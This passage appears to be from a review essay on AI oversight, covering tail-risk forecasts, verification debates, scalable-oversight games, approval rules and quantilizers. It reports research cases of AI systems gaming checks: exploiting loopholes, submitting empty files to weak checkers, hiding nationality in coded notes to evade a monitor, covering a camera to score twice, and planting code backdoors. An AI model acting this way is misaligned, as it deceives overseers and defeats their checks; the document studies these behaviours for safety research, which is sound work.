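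When Jones and colleagues forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. They also forecast, with small errors, how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under various instructions, though a model may act differently when it isn't given two options. Their test requests came from the same source as the later requests, and no simulated user changed tactics after a refusal.

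Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later found a serious weakness in the method. They used it to forecast, for real user requests labelled toxic, the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested. They explain that a small sample may contain no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of request. If one request in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards, a test of a million will probably include none, while 10 billion real requests will include about 100. The line then describes only the ordinary requests. If those carry little information about the dangerous ones, a better way of drawing the line cannot fix this.

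Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the models instead of the forecast, training them on the forecast's errors so that a model's worst behaviour would fall closer to the forecast. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 in a game where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple navigation task. It also made the worst failures less severe. The approach is promising for an overseer who controls the training, though both tasks are much simpler than the plans an overseer would need to approve.

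Other researchers try to observe rare behaviour more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes sampling responses from a deliberately unsafe model and reweighting them to match the model under test. The method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. OpenAI simulates how people will use a model after release, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), this method also becomes imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

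All of these forecasts require someone to name a behaviour first, and then they estimate how often a model will do it. The Good–Turing estimate gives the chance of a behaviour nobody has named, but it can't describe that behaviour. An overseer who worries about unforeseen strategies needs this second kind of estimate more, but a stronger search makes it unreliable.

### Sudden changes as capability grows

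An early study suggested that surprises don't always increase steadily with capability, so overseers may not be able to anticipate them by watching the trend. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained agents of varying capability on flawed rewards. More capable agents often got a higher measured reward but a worse real result, and in some cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability.

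In one experiment, agents controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers rewarded average speed, although they wanted short journeys. Agents with small networks let the car merge. Agents with larger networks stopped it on the slip road, since merging would have slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped car never reached its destination.

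Later studies of language models mostly support the general trend. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that training models to reason increased their use of loopholes, and *SpecBench* found a wider gap between measured and real performance when agents took more steps. But the trend has exceptions, such as the Claude models that used no loopholes in Thaman's and Vaid's tests. These studies don't establish how often a change is abrupt.

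An abrupt change in behaviour can have a gradual cause. Suppose each draft has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using a high-scoring strategy. A program that keeps the best draft will find the strategy on 1% of jobs with 100 drafts, 10% with 1,000, 63% with 10,000 and almost 100% with 100,000. Someone who tested the program at 100 drafts and again at 100,000 would see a complete change in behaviour, even though the probability per draft stayed the same. Measuring that probability early, as Jones and colleagues do, would give some warning, but not if the weaker system can't produce the strategy at all, which may have been the case for some of the small networks.

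### Six candidate predictors

Depth and the amount of search might help an overseer predict a surprise. The cases from games, engineering and AI agents suggest four more features that might help.

| Predictor | Kind of evidence | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the solution | Measured in chess | Critical depth ranks counter-intuitive positions fairly well (Feng and colleagues), and brilliant moves look better after longer searches (Zaidi and Guerzhoy) |
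| Conflict with taught rules | Mostly anecdotes | Experts had rejected AlphaGo's shoulder hit, Libratus's huge bets and splitting in backgammon |
| Amount of search | Derived for independent drafts; measured in part | More drafts allow a larger departure from human choices (Beirami and colleagues), but stronger chess engines matched people more often |
| Length of prior human study | Anecdotes that point both ways | AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences, but experts were wrong about two bishops against a knight for 132 years |
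| Openness of the physical or software setting | Anecdotes and argument | Thompson's circuit used effects that a digital designer would have ignored |
| Gap between measure and intention | Measured for known loopholes; anecdotes for unforeseen ones | Closing gaps made exploits much rarer in Thaman's tests |

Few studies have tested even the measured predictors against expectations that overseers wrote down beforehand. The chess studies use admiration or hand-picked examples as proxies for surprise, and the loophole studies mostly count behaviour the researchers already had in mind.

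Conflict with taught rules should be easy to test in chess, where beginners learn rules such as not giving up material without a reason. The penalty for captures in Feng and colleagues' formula is a partial test, but adding it to critical depth did not improve predictions on the test positions. This is weak evidence against the predictor, because many of the rules a move can break don't involve captures.

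Prior study, as it stands, is the least reliable of the six predictors. After a century of study, experts will have found many of a subject's good strategies, but they may also have stopped questioning a few false beliefs, as Go professionals apparently had. It might be more useful to ask how recently anyone has tested the accepted rules against a strong opponent or a new kind of search.

The predictors also overlap. An open setting tends to leave more gaps between what the score measures and what its designers intend, because nobody can write a score that covers everything a physical part might do. A larger search can reach deeper solutions. If these features rise together, an overseer who counts each one separately will overestimate the risk, and studies that examine one feature at a time can't show how much each contributes.

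Researchers could test how well the six features predict surprise by rating a few hundred tasks on each. Before the search runs, overseers would list the kinds of strategy they foresee, with probabilities. Judges who don't know the ratings would then decide whether the result was on the list. The tasks would need to include many where nothing surprising happens, since the collections of anecdotes leave those out. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with a stronger search, because a feature that predicts surprise in a search of 100 drafts may predict little in one of 10,000.

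Until then, overseers can measure two of the features on their own tasks with fairly little effort. They can increase the search budget in steps to see when the plan changes, and they can try to exploit their own measure to find gaps between it and what they intend. Neither step requires them to predict the plan. Of the six features, only the gap between measure and intention directly affects whether a surprise will be unwelcome, so it probably deserves most of their time.

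## Judging a plan one could not have found

An overseer who can't predict a plan will usually still see it before it goes ahead. If people can reliably tell good plans from bad ones when they see them, it matters much less that they couldn't have listed them beforehand. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, is the best-known defender of this view, which assumes that checking a strategy someone presents is easier than finding it.

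### Easier, but not always easy

Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a clear example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, nobody else can in practice recover them from the product, but anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer in a split second. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives Sudoku puzzles and websites as further examples. Engineers need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but checking whether the site works takes very little time.

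In chess, checking a plan can be vastly easier than finding one and still be far beyond any person. Suppose each side always has 30 legal moves, and a player wants to know whether they can force a win within three moves by each side. A search without shortcuts has to go through 30⁶ = 729 million sequences. If somebody supplies a plan that gives a move for every possible reply, only the replies can vary, which leaves 30³ = 27,000 sequences to check. With ten moves each, though, checking such a plan means going through 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences.

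John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the usual examples are a biased sample, because they come from problems whose answers are easy to check. His counterexample is that anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can tell for every program whether it will stop. Christiano replied that overseers don't have to judge every program. They can send back one they can't understand, just as someone who asked for a pile of sand six inches tall and got one of 6.000001 inches can ask for a taller pile.

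That works only if the overseer notices that something is unclear. Wentworth points out that an adversary would look for plans that seem clear but are not. Even without an adversary, experts can miss a flaw for years. For 11 years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map, until one of them found the mistake.

Christiano's stronger reply is that an AI system can help overseers by pointing out flaws. It is very hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but usually easy to confirm one that someone else points out. Jan Leike, who also works on alignment, makes the same case in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. Christiano had looked at entries from a contest for harmful code that looks innocent, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone showed them where to look.

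Wentworth was not persuaded. He argued that if some flaws were hard to recognise even when pointed out, people would mostly fail to recognise examples of them. He also mentioned juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though lawyers on each side point out the other's mistakes. Christiano answered that researchers could measure whether people need one hour, ten or a hundred to see a flaw, and that in software someone can settle the matter by carrying out the attack. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement easier to test than most arguments about advanced AI.

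A different reader raised what may be the harder problem, which is that fixing every flaw an AI system reports doesn't establish that none are left. One example is enough to prove that a flaw exists, but proving that there are none means ruling them out in every situation the plan might meet. If a plan has ten flaws and the system has an independent 90% chance of finding each, it finds all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

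### What the overseer does not know to look for

Checking a plan can make up for a lack of foresight only if overseers have a test they trust or can trace the plan's consequences themselves. The proposer must also not have been selected for producing plans that look good to them. Wentworth's case against relying on checks is mainly about the test. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't know to look for. He expects work that people delegate to AI to go wrong in the same way.

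One reader replied that learning more about popular products had mostly revealed clever features. Wentworth's claim is also weaker than it sounds, because a buyer who misses some defects in a refrigerator still gets a much better one than they could build. But a moderately bad plan for controlling a powerful AI system, unlike a moderately bad refrigerator, might be intolerable.

Wentworth and Christiano tested one of their disagreements on a portable air conditioner, predicting beforehand how much a second hose would improve it. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports that the improvement on the agreed measure was much smaller than either had predicted. Wentworth also concluded that the measure had mostly failed to capture what they wanted to know. They chose a poor test despite being careful, agreeing on it in advance and having the machine in front of them.

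Tracing consequences can be just as hard. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their part correctly. If each part is right 99% of the time, the product works 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. When it fails, the probability that a particular worker's part was faulty rises only from 1% to 0.01/0.63 ≈ 1.6%. The worker may never find out whether they did their part correctly, and someone who has to approve that part beforehand has even less evidence.

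### A cooler house in the tenth century

Someone in the tenth century guessing how people would cool their homes a thousand years later might suggest building somewhere colder, or running a stream through the living room. They would not think of an air conditioner, and they would learn little from an exact blueprint of one. The machine heats a fluid by compressing it, releases that heat outdoors, and then cools the fluid by letting it expand. An observer who doesn't know how pressure affects temperature has no reason to expect cold air from this design.

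An agent is strongly uncontainable in a domain if it can find strategies that overseers would not recognise as solutions even when shown them, unless they also learned facts they were missing. Yudkowsky's example in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is an air conditioner shown to an observer from the thirteenth century. He thinks people are in the observer's position when it comes to human psychology, since optical illusions and hypnosis show how poorly they understand their own minds. Strong uncontainability doesn't apply everywhere. A perfect player of noughts and crosses makes no moves we can't understand, and we can be confident that no chemist, however clever, can turn lead into gold by an ordinary chemical process.

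Yudkowsky argues more broadly that an AI powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI would use plans that depend on facts people don't know, so people couldn't work out the results from their own knowledge. He concludes that if someone can fully understand all the effects of an AI's actions beforehand, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain.

The claim that overseers cannot judge a plan they could not have found is too strong as a general rule. A chess engine can show a club player a forced mate that the player would never have found but can check completely in a few minutes. Overseers also approve human plans without understanding all their effects. The claim is much more convincing for plans that act on the whole world, where nobody can list all the possible responses, and when the proposer is trying to deceive them.

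The tenth-century observer could also switch the machine on and feel the air, an option missing from Yudkowsky's argument. A trial can replace an explanation when it is easy to run and does nothing irreversible, but it only reveals effects that appear during the trial. Feeling the cold air would not have revealed that the refrigerants in many twentieth-century machines would damage the ozone layer, which their inventors didn't know either.

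### From proofs to parking permits

Mathematical proofs are among the easiest cases to check. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof can run to thousands of lines that no person has read. The overseer has to trust the checker and understand the statement it has confirmed, but doesn't need to follow the argument or have anticipated it.

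The statement is the weak point. Suppose that an overseer asks for a sorting program together with a proof that

for every input, the numbers in the output are in order.

GenProg's empty list satisfies this statement. For sorting, adding one line to the statement fixes the problem. For larger programs, Wentworth thinks that specifying exactly what one wants takes at least as much work as writing the code. He adds that if an AI gave him a proof that a certain refrigerator was best for him, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were correct. A proof checker would catch faulty steps in the proof, but it wouldn't detect errors in those assumptions.

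A line of play in chess is somewhat harder to check. The rules are complete, and an overseer can try a reply and ask for the engine's answer. But most lines end in a position that the engine rates as better rather than in mate, so the overseer has to trust that rating or keep trying replies.

An overseer can test a physical design, but only under a sample of the conditions it will meet. If a design fails with probability p each time it runs, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the overseer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but they would need about three million to be equally confident that it is below one in a million. These figures also assume that the tests resemble real use. That assumption can fail, as with Thompson's circuit, which depended on the temperature of his laboratory.

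Plans for institutions and markets are usually the hardest to check. Suppose a program proposes a new parking permit system for a city. The council can't compare the same city with and without the system, and the effects will take years to appear and will mix with those of changes in fuel prices and employment. Residents will also look for ways around the rules. The council can still check the arithmetic and try the permits in one district, but residents who park just outside it will make the trial look better than the full scheme would be.

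### Advice from two liars and an honest player

*Deception Chess* describes a small experiment on how people choose between advisers who know more than they do, organised in November 2023 by a LessWrong user called Zane. A weak player faced a chess program and took advice from three stronger players over a chat server. Two of them wanted him to lose, and he didn't know which.

The player, Alex, had a rating of very roughly 850, the advisers were around 1550, and Zane put the program at 1200 to 1300. By the standard rating formula, a player who is 400 points weaker has an expected score of

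1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11 ≈ 9%.

Alex won, so the advice probably helped him, though the program made several bad mistakes. He found it much easier to judge the suggested moves than to think of good ones himself. But he gave a 70% probability that the wrong person was honest.

At one point in the game, the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move, and one of the liars invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed the liar and avoided the move. An engine later confirmed that the queen would have been in trouble. Near the end, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a winning endgame. Everyone found the sacrifice suspicious, and Alex turned it down. An overseer who expects deception may therefore reject the surprising plans that the search was meant to find.

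The second game had a larger gap in skill between the player and his advisers. The player was new to chess and sometimes misread the notation, while the advisers were rated roughly 1900 on a popular chess website. He lost the game. He made the decisive mistake when he was short of time, taking a rook on a liar's advice and losing his queen as a result. The honest adviser had insisted that the move was a terrible blunder. Afterwards, once he had learned that there were two liars, the player identified both correctly, whereas the winner of the first game had misjudged his advisers.

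Zane organised only two games, both between amateurs. They can't establish much and are now mainly of historical interest. They suggest that checking gets harder as the gap in skill grows, because the novice could follow arguments only one or two moves deep and otherwise had to rely on general principles, which either side could quote.

### How oversight changes with the gap in ability

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a larger number of games with language models in both roles. One model, the Guard, tried to catch or stop another, the Houdini. They gave each model a separate rating for each role, so that

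P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's.

They then compared these ratings with a general rating g, taken from a website where users vote for the better of two answers. They proposed a three-part law. Below some level g₁, a model can't play the game and its game rating stays flat. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, the game rating rises linearly with slope α. Above g₂, the model plays as well as possible and its game rating is flat again. Programs that models wrote for a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

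The researchers fitted lines to results from four games that resemble oversight, then used those lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points higher than the Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer in a group | 13.5% |
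| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would get 50%.

These estimates already include the benefit of overseeing in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so more stages aren't always better. Suppose that both slopes are 1 and a Guard has a 500-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. If the strongest model is 400 points above the trusted one in general ability, a single stage succeeds 64% of the time. With two stages of 200 points, each succeeds 85% of the time, so the overall success rate is 72%. With three equal stages, the overall rate falls to 71%.

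The detailed results are more encouraging than the table. In the debates and the wargames, more capable Houdinis did hardly any better than weaker ones, while more capable Guards did better. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often as Houdinis, but only because more of their backdoors worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working backdoor if a stronger model had written it, which supports Christiano a little.

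Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence has limits. The models were told to deceive but had not been trained to do it. People could often spot the backdoors easily, and pretending to escape in a story is very different from escaping. Some of the models tested, such as GPT-4o, are far behind current ones. The 400-point estimates are best read as an example of how one could calculate the chance of successful oversight, not as forecasts.

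### When approval is the score

Judging such a plan is harder if the proposer was trained to win approval. According to MIRI's list of dangers, human raters make regular, predictable errors. So a system that learns to predict their approval will learn the errors too.

A simple model shows what repeated selection could do. Suppose half of a program's plans are sound, and the overseer approves 90% of those. Nearly all the others have ordinary flaws, and the overseer approves 10% of them. One plan in 1,000 has a flaw the overseer can't see, and the overseer always approves such plans. Each round of training makes each kind of plan more or less common in proportion to how often the overseer approves it.

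| Rounds of training | Plans approved | Plans with a flaw | Flawed plans approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 90% | 0.4% | 70% |
| 30 | 90% | 4.5% | nearly 100% |
| 60 | 95% | 53% | nearly 100% |

At first, training removes almost all the flawed plans. But more and more of those that remain have flaws the overseer can't see, and these plans have a slight advantage over sound ones because the overseer never rejects them. By round 60, most plans are flawed and the approval rate is higher than ever. The overseer's judgement hasn't changed, but their error rate has risen because training changed which flawed plans they saw. The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the overseer never learning about the hidden flaw from how the plans turn out.

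An early experiment suggests that weak judges make the kind of mistake that would start this process. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models as stand-ins for human judges. The judges answered 128 two-choice questions from each of nine tasks. In one arrangement, a stronger model picked an answer and argued for it while the judge asked questions. The judge was equally convinced whether the stronger model was right or wrong, so training on the judge's approval would have rewarded confident mistakes as much as correct answers.

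Judges did better when a second model argued for the other answer. They were much better at noticing when the first model had chosen wrongly, and only a bit worse when it had chosen correctly. But they did clearly better than judges who had no help only when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. On most other tasks, debate helped little or not at all. Kenton and colleagues did not train any model on the verdicts, so their results don't show how training would change the judges' errors. The models they used are also long out of date.

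### Plans that only their author can carry out

An overseer can check a plan correctly and still be wrong to adopt it. A chess engine may rate a position as winning because it would play the next ten moves perfectly, but a person who follows only its first suggestion may end up in a position they can't handle. Perhaps for this reason, some grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas chose a simpler move than AlphaZero's.

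Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tried to measure the problem. For each move in the engine's main line, he took the gap Δ between its ratings of the best and second-best moves, in hundredths of a pawn. He assumed that a player chooses the best of those two with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)),

where Δ₀ is about 10 for an expert, 50 for an intermediate player and 100 for a beginner. The difficulty of a line is the sum of −log₂ p over its moves, which gives the number of bits a player has to deal with.

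Suppose every gap in a line of eight moves, four by each side, is half a pawn, so Δ = 50. The expert gets each move right 99.3% of the time and the whole line right 95% of the time. The intermediate player gets the whole line right about 8% of the time (3.6 bits), and the beginner about 2% (5.5 bits).

Barthelemy applied this to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. He treated lines above 4 bits as too hard to manage comfortably. Lines for beginners averaged between 6 and 7 bits throughout the game, while lines for experts were often below 4, except in the opening and late in the game. He concludes that engine ratings often have little practical value for most players.

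The measure probably exaggerates the difficulty. If the two best moves are equally good, it counts a full bit, even though the player could choose either without harm. Barthelemy also assumed the players' abilities from earlier research and did not watch beginners try to follow the lines. His general point is still sound, because a line's value to a player depends on whether they can continue it.

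Advice that continues through the game avoids much of the problem. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (2024) describes games of Diplomacy in which an AI adviser suggested moves and messages throughout. A typical game eliminates three or four players, but of the five novices who received both kinds of advice, only one was eliminated, and the other four finished with more territory than they started with. Message advice alone did not help. The sample is very small, but these novices did well with plans they could hardly have produced themselves, and they continued to receive advice as they carried those plans out.

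An overseer therefore has to ask who will carry out the rest of a plan. Suppose that a program offers the drainage engineers two schemes. The first succeeds 90% of the time if the program runs it to the end, but only 20% of the time if the engineers have to take over. The second succeeds 70% and 65% of the time. If q is the chance that the engineers have to take over, the first scheme is better only when

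0.9 − 0.7q > 0.7 − 0.05q,

which means that q must be below about 31%. Engineers who choose the first scheme also have a strong reason not to switch the program off halfway, even if they begin to distrust it.

### How closely people read what agents propose

The arguments for checking assume that someone does the checking. AI agents often ask users to approve actions as they work, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) collect evidence that users review these requests badly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Users who face repeated requests develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention. The agent's reasoning, tool use and intermediate results also arrive faster than anyone can read them.

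Even experienced developers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. They treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both assumptions are usually reasonable, but they fail in the cases that overseers most need to catch, such as when the agents submitted empty files to a weak checker.

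Rare problems are especially easy to miss. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and will see a harmful request only about once every five days.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that using automation erodes the skills people need to supervise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to step in as the system does more by itself. The evidence that this happens with AI agents is still early, and some of it is self-reported. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper arguing for better-designed oversight, so it is better evidence that careless review happens than of how many harmful actions get through.

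Careless approvals can also affect later systems, because developers commonly train language models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight could feed back into training. If reviewers approve a plan because they are tired, the next model may learn to produce more plans like it.

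## Rules for approving plans that cannot be foreseen

Reviewers who are too tired or too busy to judge every plan can still decide in advance which plans they will accept. They don't have to predict what the search will return, as long as their rule covers it. Vinge's principle implies that any approval of a more capable system has to work this way. But approval rules differ a lot in how much the overseer has to know, what they guarantee and how many good plans they exclude.

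### Why a good rule rejects some good plans

Economists have studied this problem for agents who are people or firms. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2008) describes a principal, who corresponds to the overseer, and an agent with several projects available. The principal can check the project the agent proposes but can't see the others. The principal first announces which kinds of project are acceptable, and the agent picks the acceptable one it likes best.

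The model grew out of a question about company mergers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a competition authority wants the largest total gain for the firm and consumers combined, and the firm could carry out either of two mergers. Merger A would earn the firm £10 million and cost consumers £2 million. Merger B would earn the firm £6 million and save consumers £5 million. If the authority accepts any merger with a positive total, the firm proposes A, for a total gain of £8 million. If it accepts only mergers that don't hurt consumers, the firm proposes B, for a total of £11 million. The stricter rule does better here, but it would do worse if A were the only merger available, because it would block a gain of £8 million.

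Armstrong and Vickers prove that if the agent sometimes has more than one project to choose from, the principal should forbid some projects that are better than nothing. Suppose the principal starts by accepting every project of positive value to them, then raises the minimum value very slightly. This excludes only projects worth almost nothing, but it sometimes makes the agent switch to another acceptable project, which will usually be worth much more.

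In their simplest worked example, a project is worth u to the agent, between 0 and 1, and v to the principal, between −1 and 1. All values are equally likely, u and v are unrelated, and the agent has μ projects on average. The best rule accepts a project only if

v ≥ μu / (4 + μu).

With ten projects on average, a project worth 0.5 to the agent must be worth at least 5/9 ≈ 0.56 to the principal to be approved. Under this rule, the principal's average gain is μ / (4 + μ). A principal who accepts every project with a positive v never gains more than 0.5 on average, because the agent chooses without regard to v.

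| Projects available on average | Average gain if the principal accepts every good project | Average gain under the best rule | Chance that the best rule leaves nothing to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 44% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 8% |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.5% |

An agent with more options should therefore face a stricter rule, though many overseers would probably give a system more freedom as it became more capable. The rule can be more lenient if the projects the agent values highly also tend to be good for the overseer. For a search, this means the rule can be looser when the score is close to what the overseer wants.

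The advice changes if the agent needs an incentive to look for projects. When finding each new project lowers the agent's payoff by 0.3, the best rule accepts some projects with a v as low as −0.52, provided the agent likes them enough. A search program needs no incentive, so its overseers can ignore this exception.

The model assumes that the principal can check what a proposed project is worth and will stick to the rule. An overseer may not be able to do either. If a program reports that it has nothing acceptable to propose, its overseer will be tempted to relax the rule, and an agent that expects this has less reason to propose anything better.

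Many searches can log the candidates they considered, which gives their overseers one advantage over a competition authority. An overseer who can judge every candidate can choose the best. But Armstrong and Vickers note that a firm could construct a second, slightly worse merger just to have another option to show, and an AI agent could pad its list in the same way.

### When approval becomes a rubber stamp

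An overseer who can't check how much a plan is worth may have the right to reject it but little control over the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. For example, a board of directors may have the right to reject any proposal and still approve nearly everything the managers send it.

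In their model, the principal and the agent each try to find out what the available projects are worth, and succeed with probabilities E and e. A principal who succeeds picks the best project, worth B. A principal who fails accepts whatever the agent recommends, because a blind guess could be disastrous. If the agent's favourite is worth a fraction a of B to the principal on average, the principal can expect

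E·B + (1 − E)·e·a·B,

minus the cost of investigating. With B = 100, E = 0.2, e = 0.9 and a = 0.6, this comes to 20 + 43.2 = 63.2. The principal has the final say every time, but the agent gets its favourite project in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases.

Rubber-stamping can therefore be a sensible response to ignorance. The model also gives a reason to expect more of it as systems improve. Raising E by one percentage point is worth (1 − a·e)·B/100 to the principal, or 0.46 in this example. If the agent always finds its favourite plan, and that plan is worth 90 to the principal, the figure falls to 0.10. Overseers thus have less reason to study the plans of a better and more trustworthy system, which leaves them less prepared for a rare plan that is much worse than the others.

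A rare but very harmful plan can make blind approval a mistake. Suppose 99 plans in 100 gain 60 each and the other loses 10,000. The average is then (99 × 60 − 10,000)/100 ≈ −41, so an overseer who can't tell the plans apart should reject them all.

Aghion and Tirole mention a better option in a footnote. If the agent can supply evidence that the principal can verify, a principal who knows nothing about the projects can withhold approval until the agent has ruled out the harmful one. In the example, that raises the average from −41 to 60. The overseer still doesn't control which plan goes ahead, but can prevent one particular harm. This requires the overseer to know which harm to ask about and the agent to be unable to fake the evidence.

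### Staying close to what people would do

An overseer who cannot name the possible harms can still limit how far the search departs from ordinary human plans, which at least have a track record. Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed doing this with a quantilizer. It ranks the plans people might choose by score and keeps the top share q. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to how often people would choose it, instead of returning the plan with the highest score. With q = 0.01, a program could approximate this by sampling 1,000 plans from the distribution of human choices, keeping the ten with the highest scores and picking one of the ten with equal probability.

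The method comes with a guarantee, which takes three steps to derive:

1. Let p(x) be the probability that a person would choose plan x, and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer returns it. The plans in the top share have a total probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make the total 1. It gives all other plans a probability of zero.
2. So Q(x) ≤ p(x)/q for every plan.
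3. Let c(x) be the harm that plan x would do, which can't be negative. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(x)·c(x) over all plans. By step 2, this is at most 1/q times the sum of p(x)·c(x), which is the expected harm of a plan drawn from the base distribution.

Suppose the expected harm of an ordinary plan is 0.001, on a scale where 1 is a disaster. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. This bound holds for any kind of harm, including kinds the overseer has never thought of. None of the other rules has such a bound.

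The quantilizer rarely returns anything unusual. With q still at 1%, a move that people would play once in 10,000 such positions, like AlphaGo's move 37, comes up at most 1% of the time, even if the search gives it a 100% chance of winning. If only one draft in a million solves a problem, the quantilizer solves it at most once in 10,000 attempts. It would never have found Thompson's circuit. It is better suited to jobs that people already do passably, where a plan from the top 1% would be an improvement.

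The quantilizer achieves the highest average score possible under its cap on each plan's probability, because it gives the best plans as much probability as the cap allows. Choosing the best of 100 independent drafts obeys the same cap, but the chosen plan ranks slightly lower on average, at the 99.0th percentile of human plans instead of the quantilizer's 99.5th.

The cap applies to a single choice, so the expected harm adds up as the program makes more choices. The harm grows much faster if the program quantilizes each step of a plan separately. With q = 0.5 at each of ten steps, a harmful sequence can become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as it was among people. The program should therefore quantilize whole plans.

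The most serious objection to quantilizers is that the base distribution may contain harmful plans. If one ordinary plan in 1,000 is a disaster, and all the disasters score in the top 1%, they make up a tenth of the plans a quantilizer chooses from when q is 0.01. An overseer who will accept at most a 1% risk has to raise q to 0.1 and settle for plans that score lower on average.

The problem is worse if the drafts come from an AI model instead of people. In tests by Prasad and colleagues, agents took a planted loophole in more than half of runs. If half of the drafts are loophole solutions, the bound at q = 0.01 is 0.5/0.01 = 50, which does not limit a probability. Loophole solutions could also easily fill the entire top 1%.

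Even truly human drafts may be less safe than they look. People sometimes lack the skill or patience to carry out a bad plan, but a program might have both. The overseer needs to know how much harm the drafts would do if the program executed them.

That is difficult to establish. To keep the risk of disaster below 1% with q = 0.01, the overseer has to know that fewer than one ordinary plan in 10,000 ends in disaster. By the usual statistical rule, that takes about 30,000 precedents without a disaster. A delivery company may have that many, but a city redesigning its drains does not.

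### Approving one step at a time

Another way to keep a system close to what people understand is to change what it learns from. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, worry about strategies that take several steps, each of which looks harmless, to earn a reward the system shouldn't get. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for its own reward and for the rewards that follow:

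r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. An early step can therefore gain credit for a trick that pays off much later. Under MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, the credit for an action is only

r₁ + a₁,

where a₁ is the overseer's own estimate of how useful the action will be in the future. The overseer has to make that estimate without seeing what the action led to.

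The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, however little they covered. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same right answer, so that trivial code would pass. It earned high rewards but did badly on better tests that it never saw. With MONA, the model earned lower rewards but did much better on the hidden tests. The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method.

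In a second setting, the model rewrote loan applications and then decided whether to accept them. The applicant's nationality affected how well the loan performed, but a monitor checked the model's notes for any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to record the nationality in a hidden code and use it in the decision, while MONA did not.

The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent moved blocks in view of a camera. The agent was supposed to score with one block, but with ordinary training it learned to cover the camera and score twice. If each block is worth one point, covering the camera earns nothing at first but leads to two points later, compared with one for honest play. Under MONA, covering the camera earns only what the overseer thinks a covered camera is worth. The overseer doesn't have to work out the agent's plan, as long as they see no good reason to cover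 the camera.

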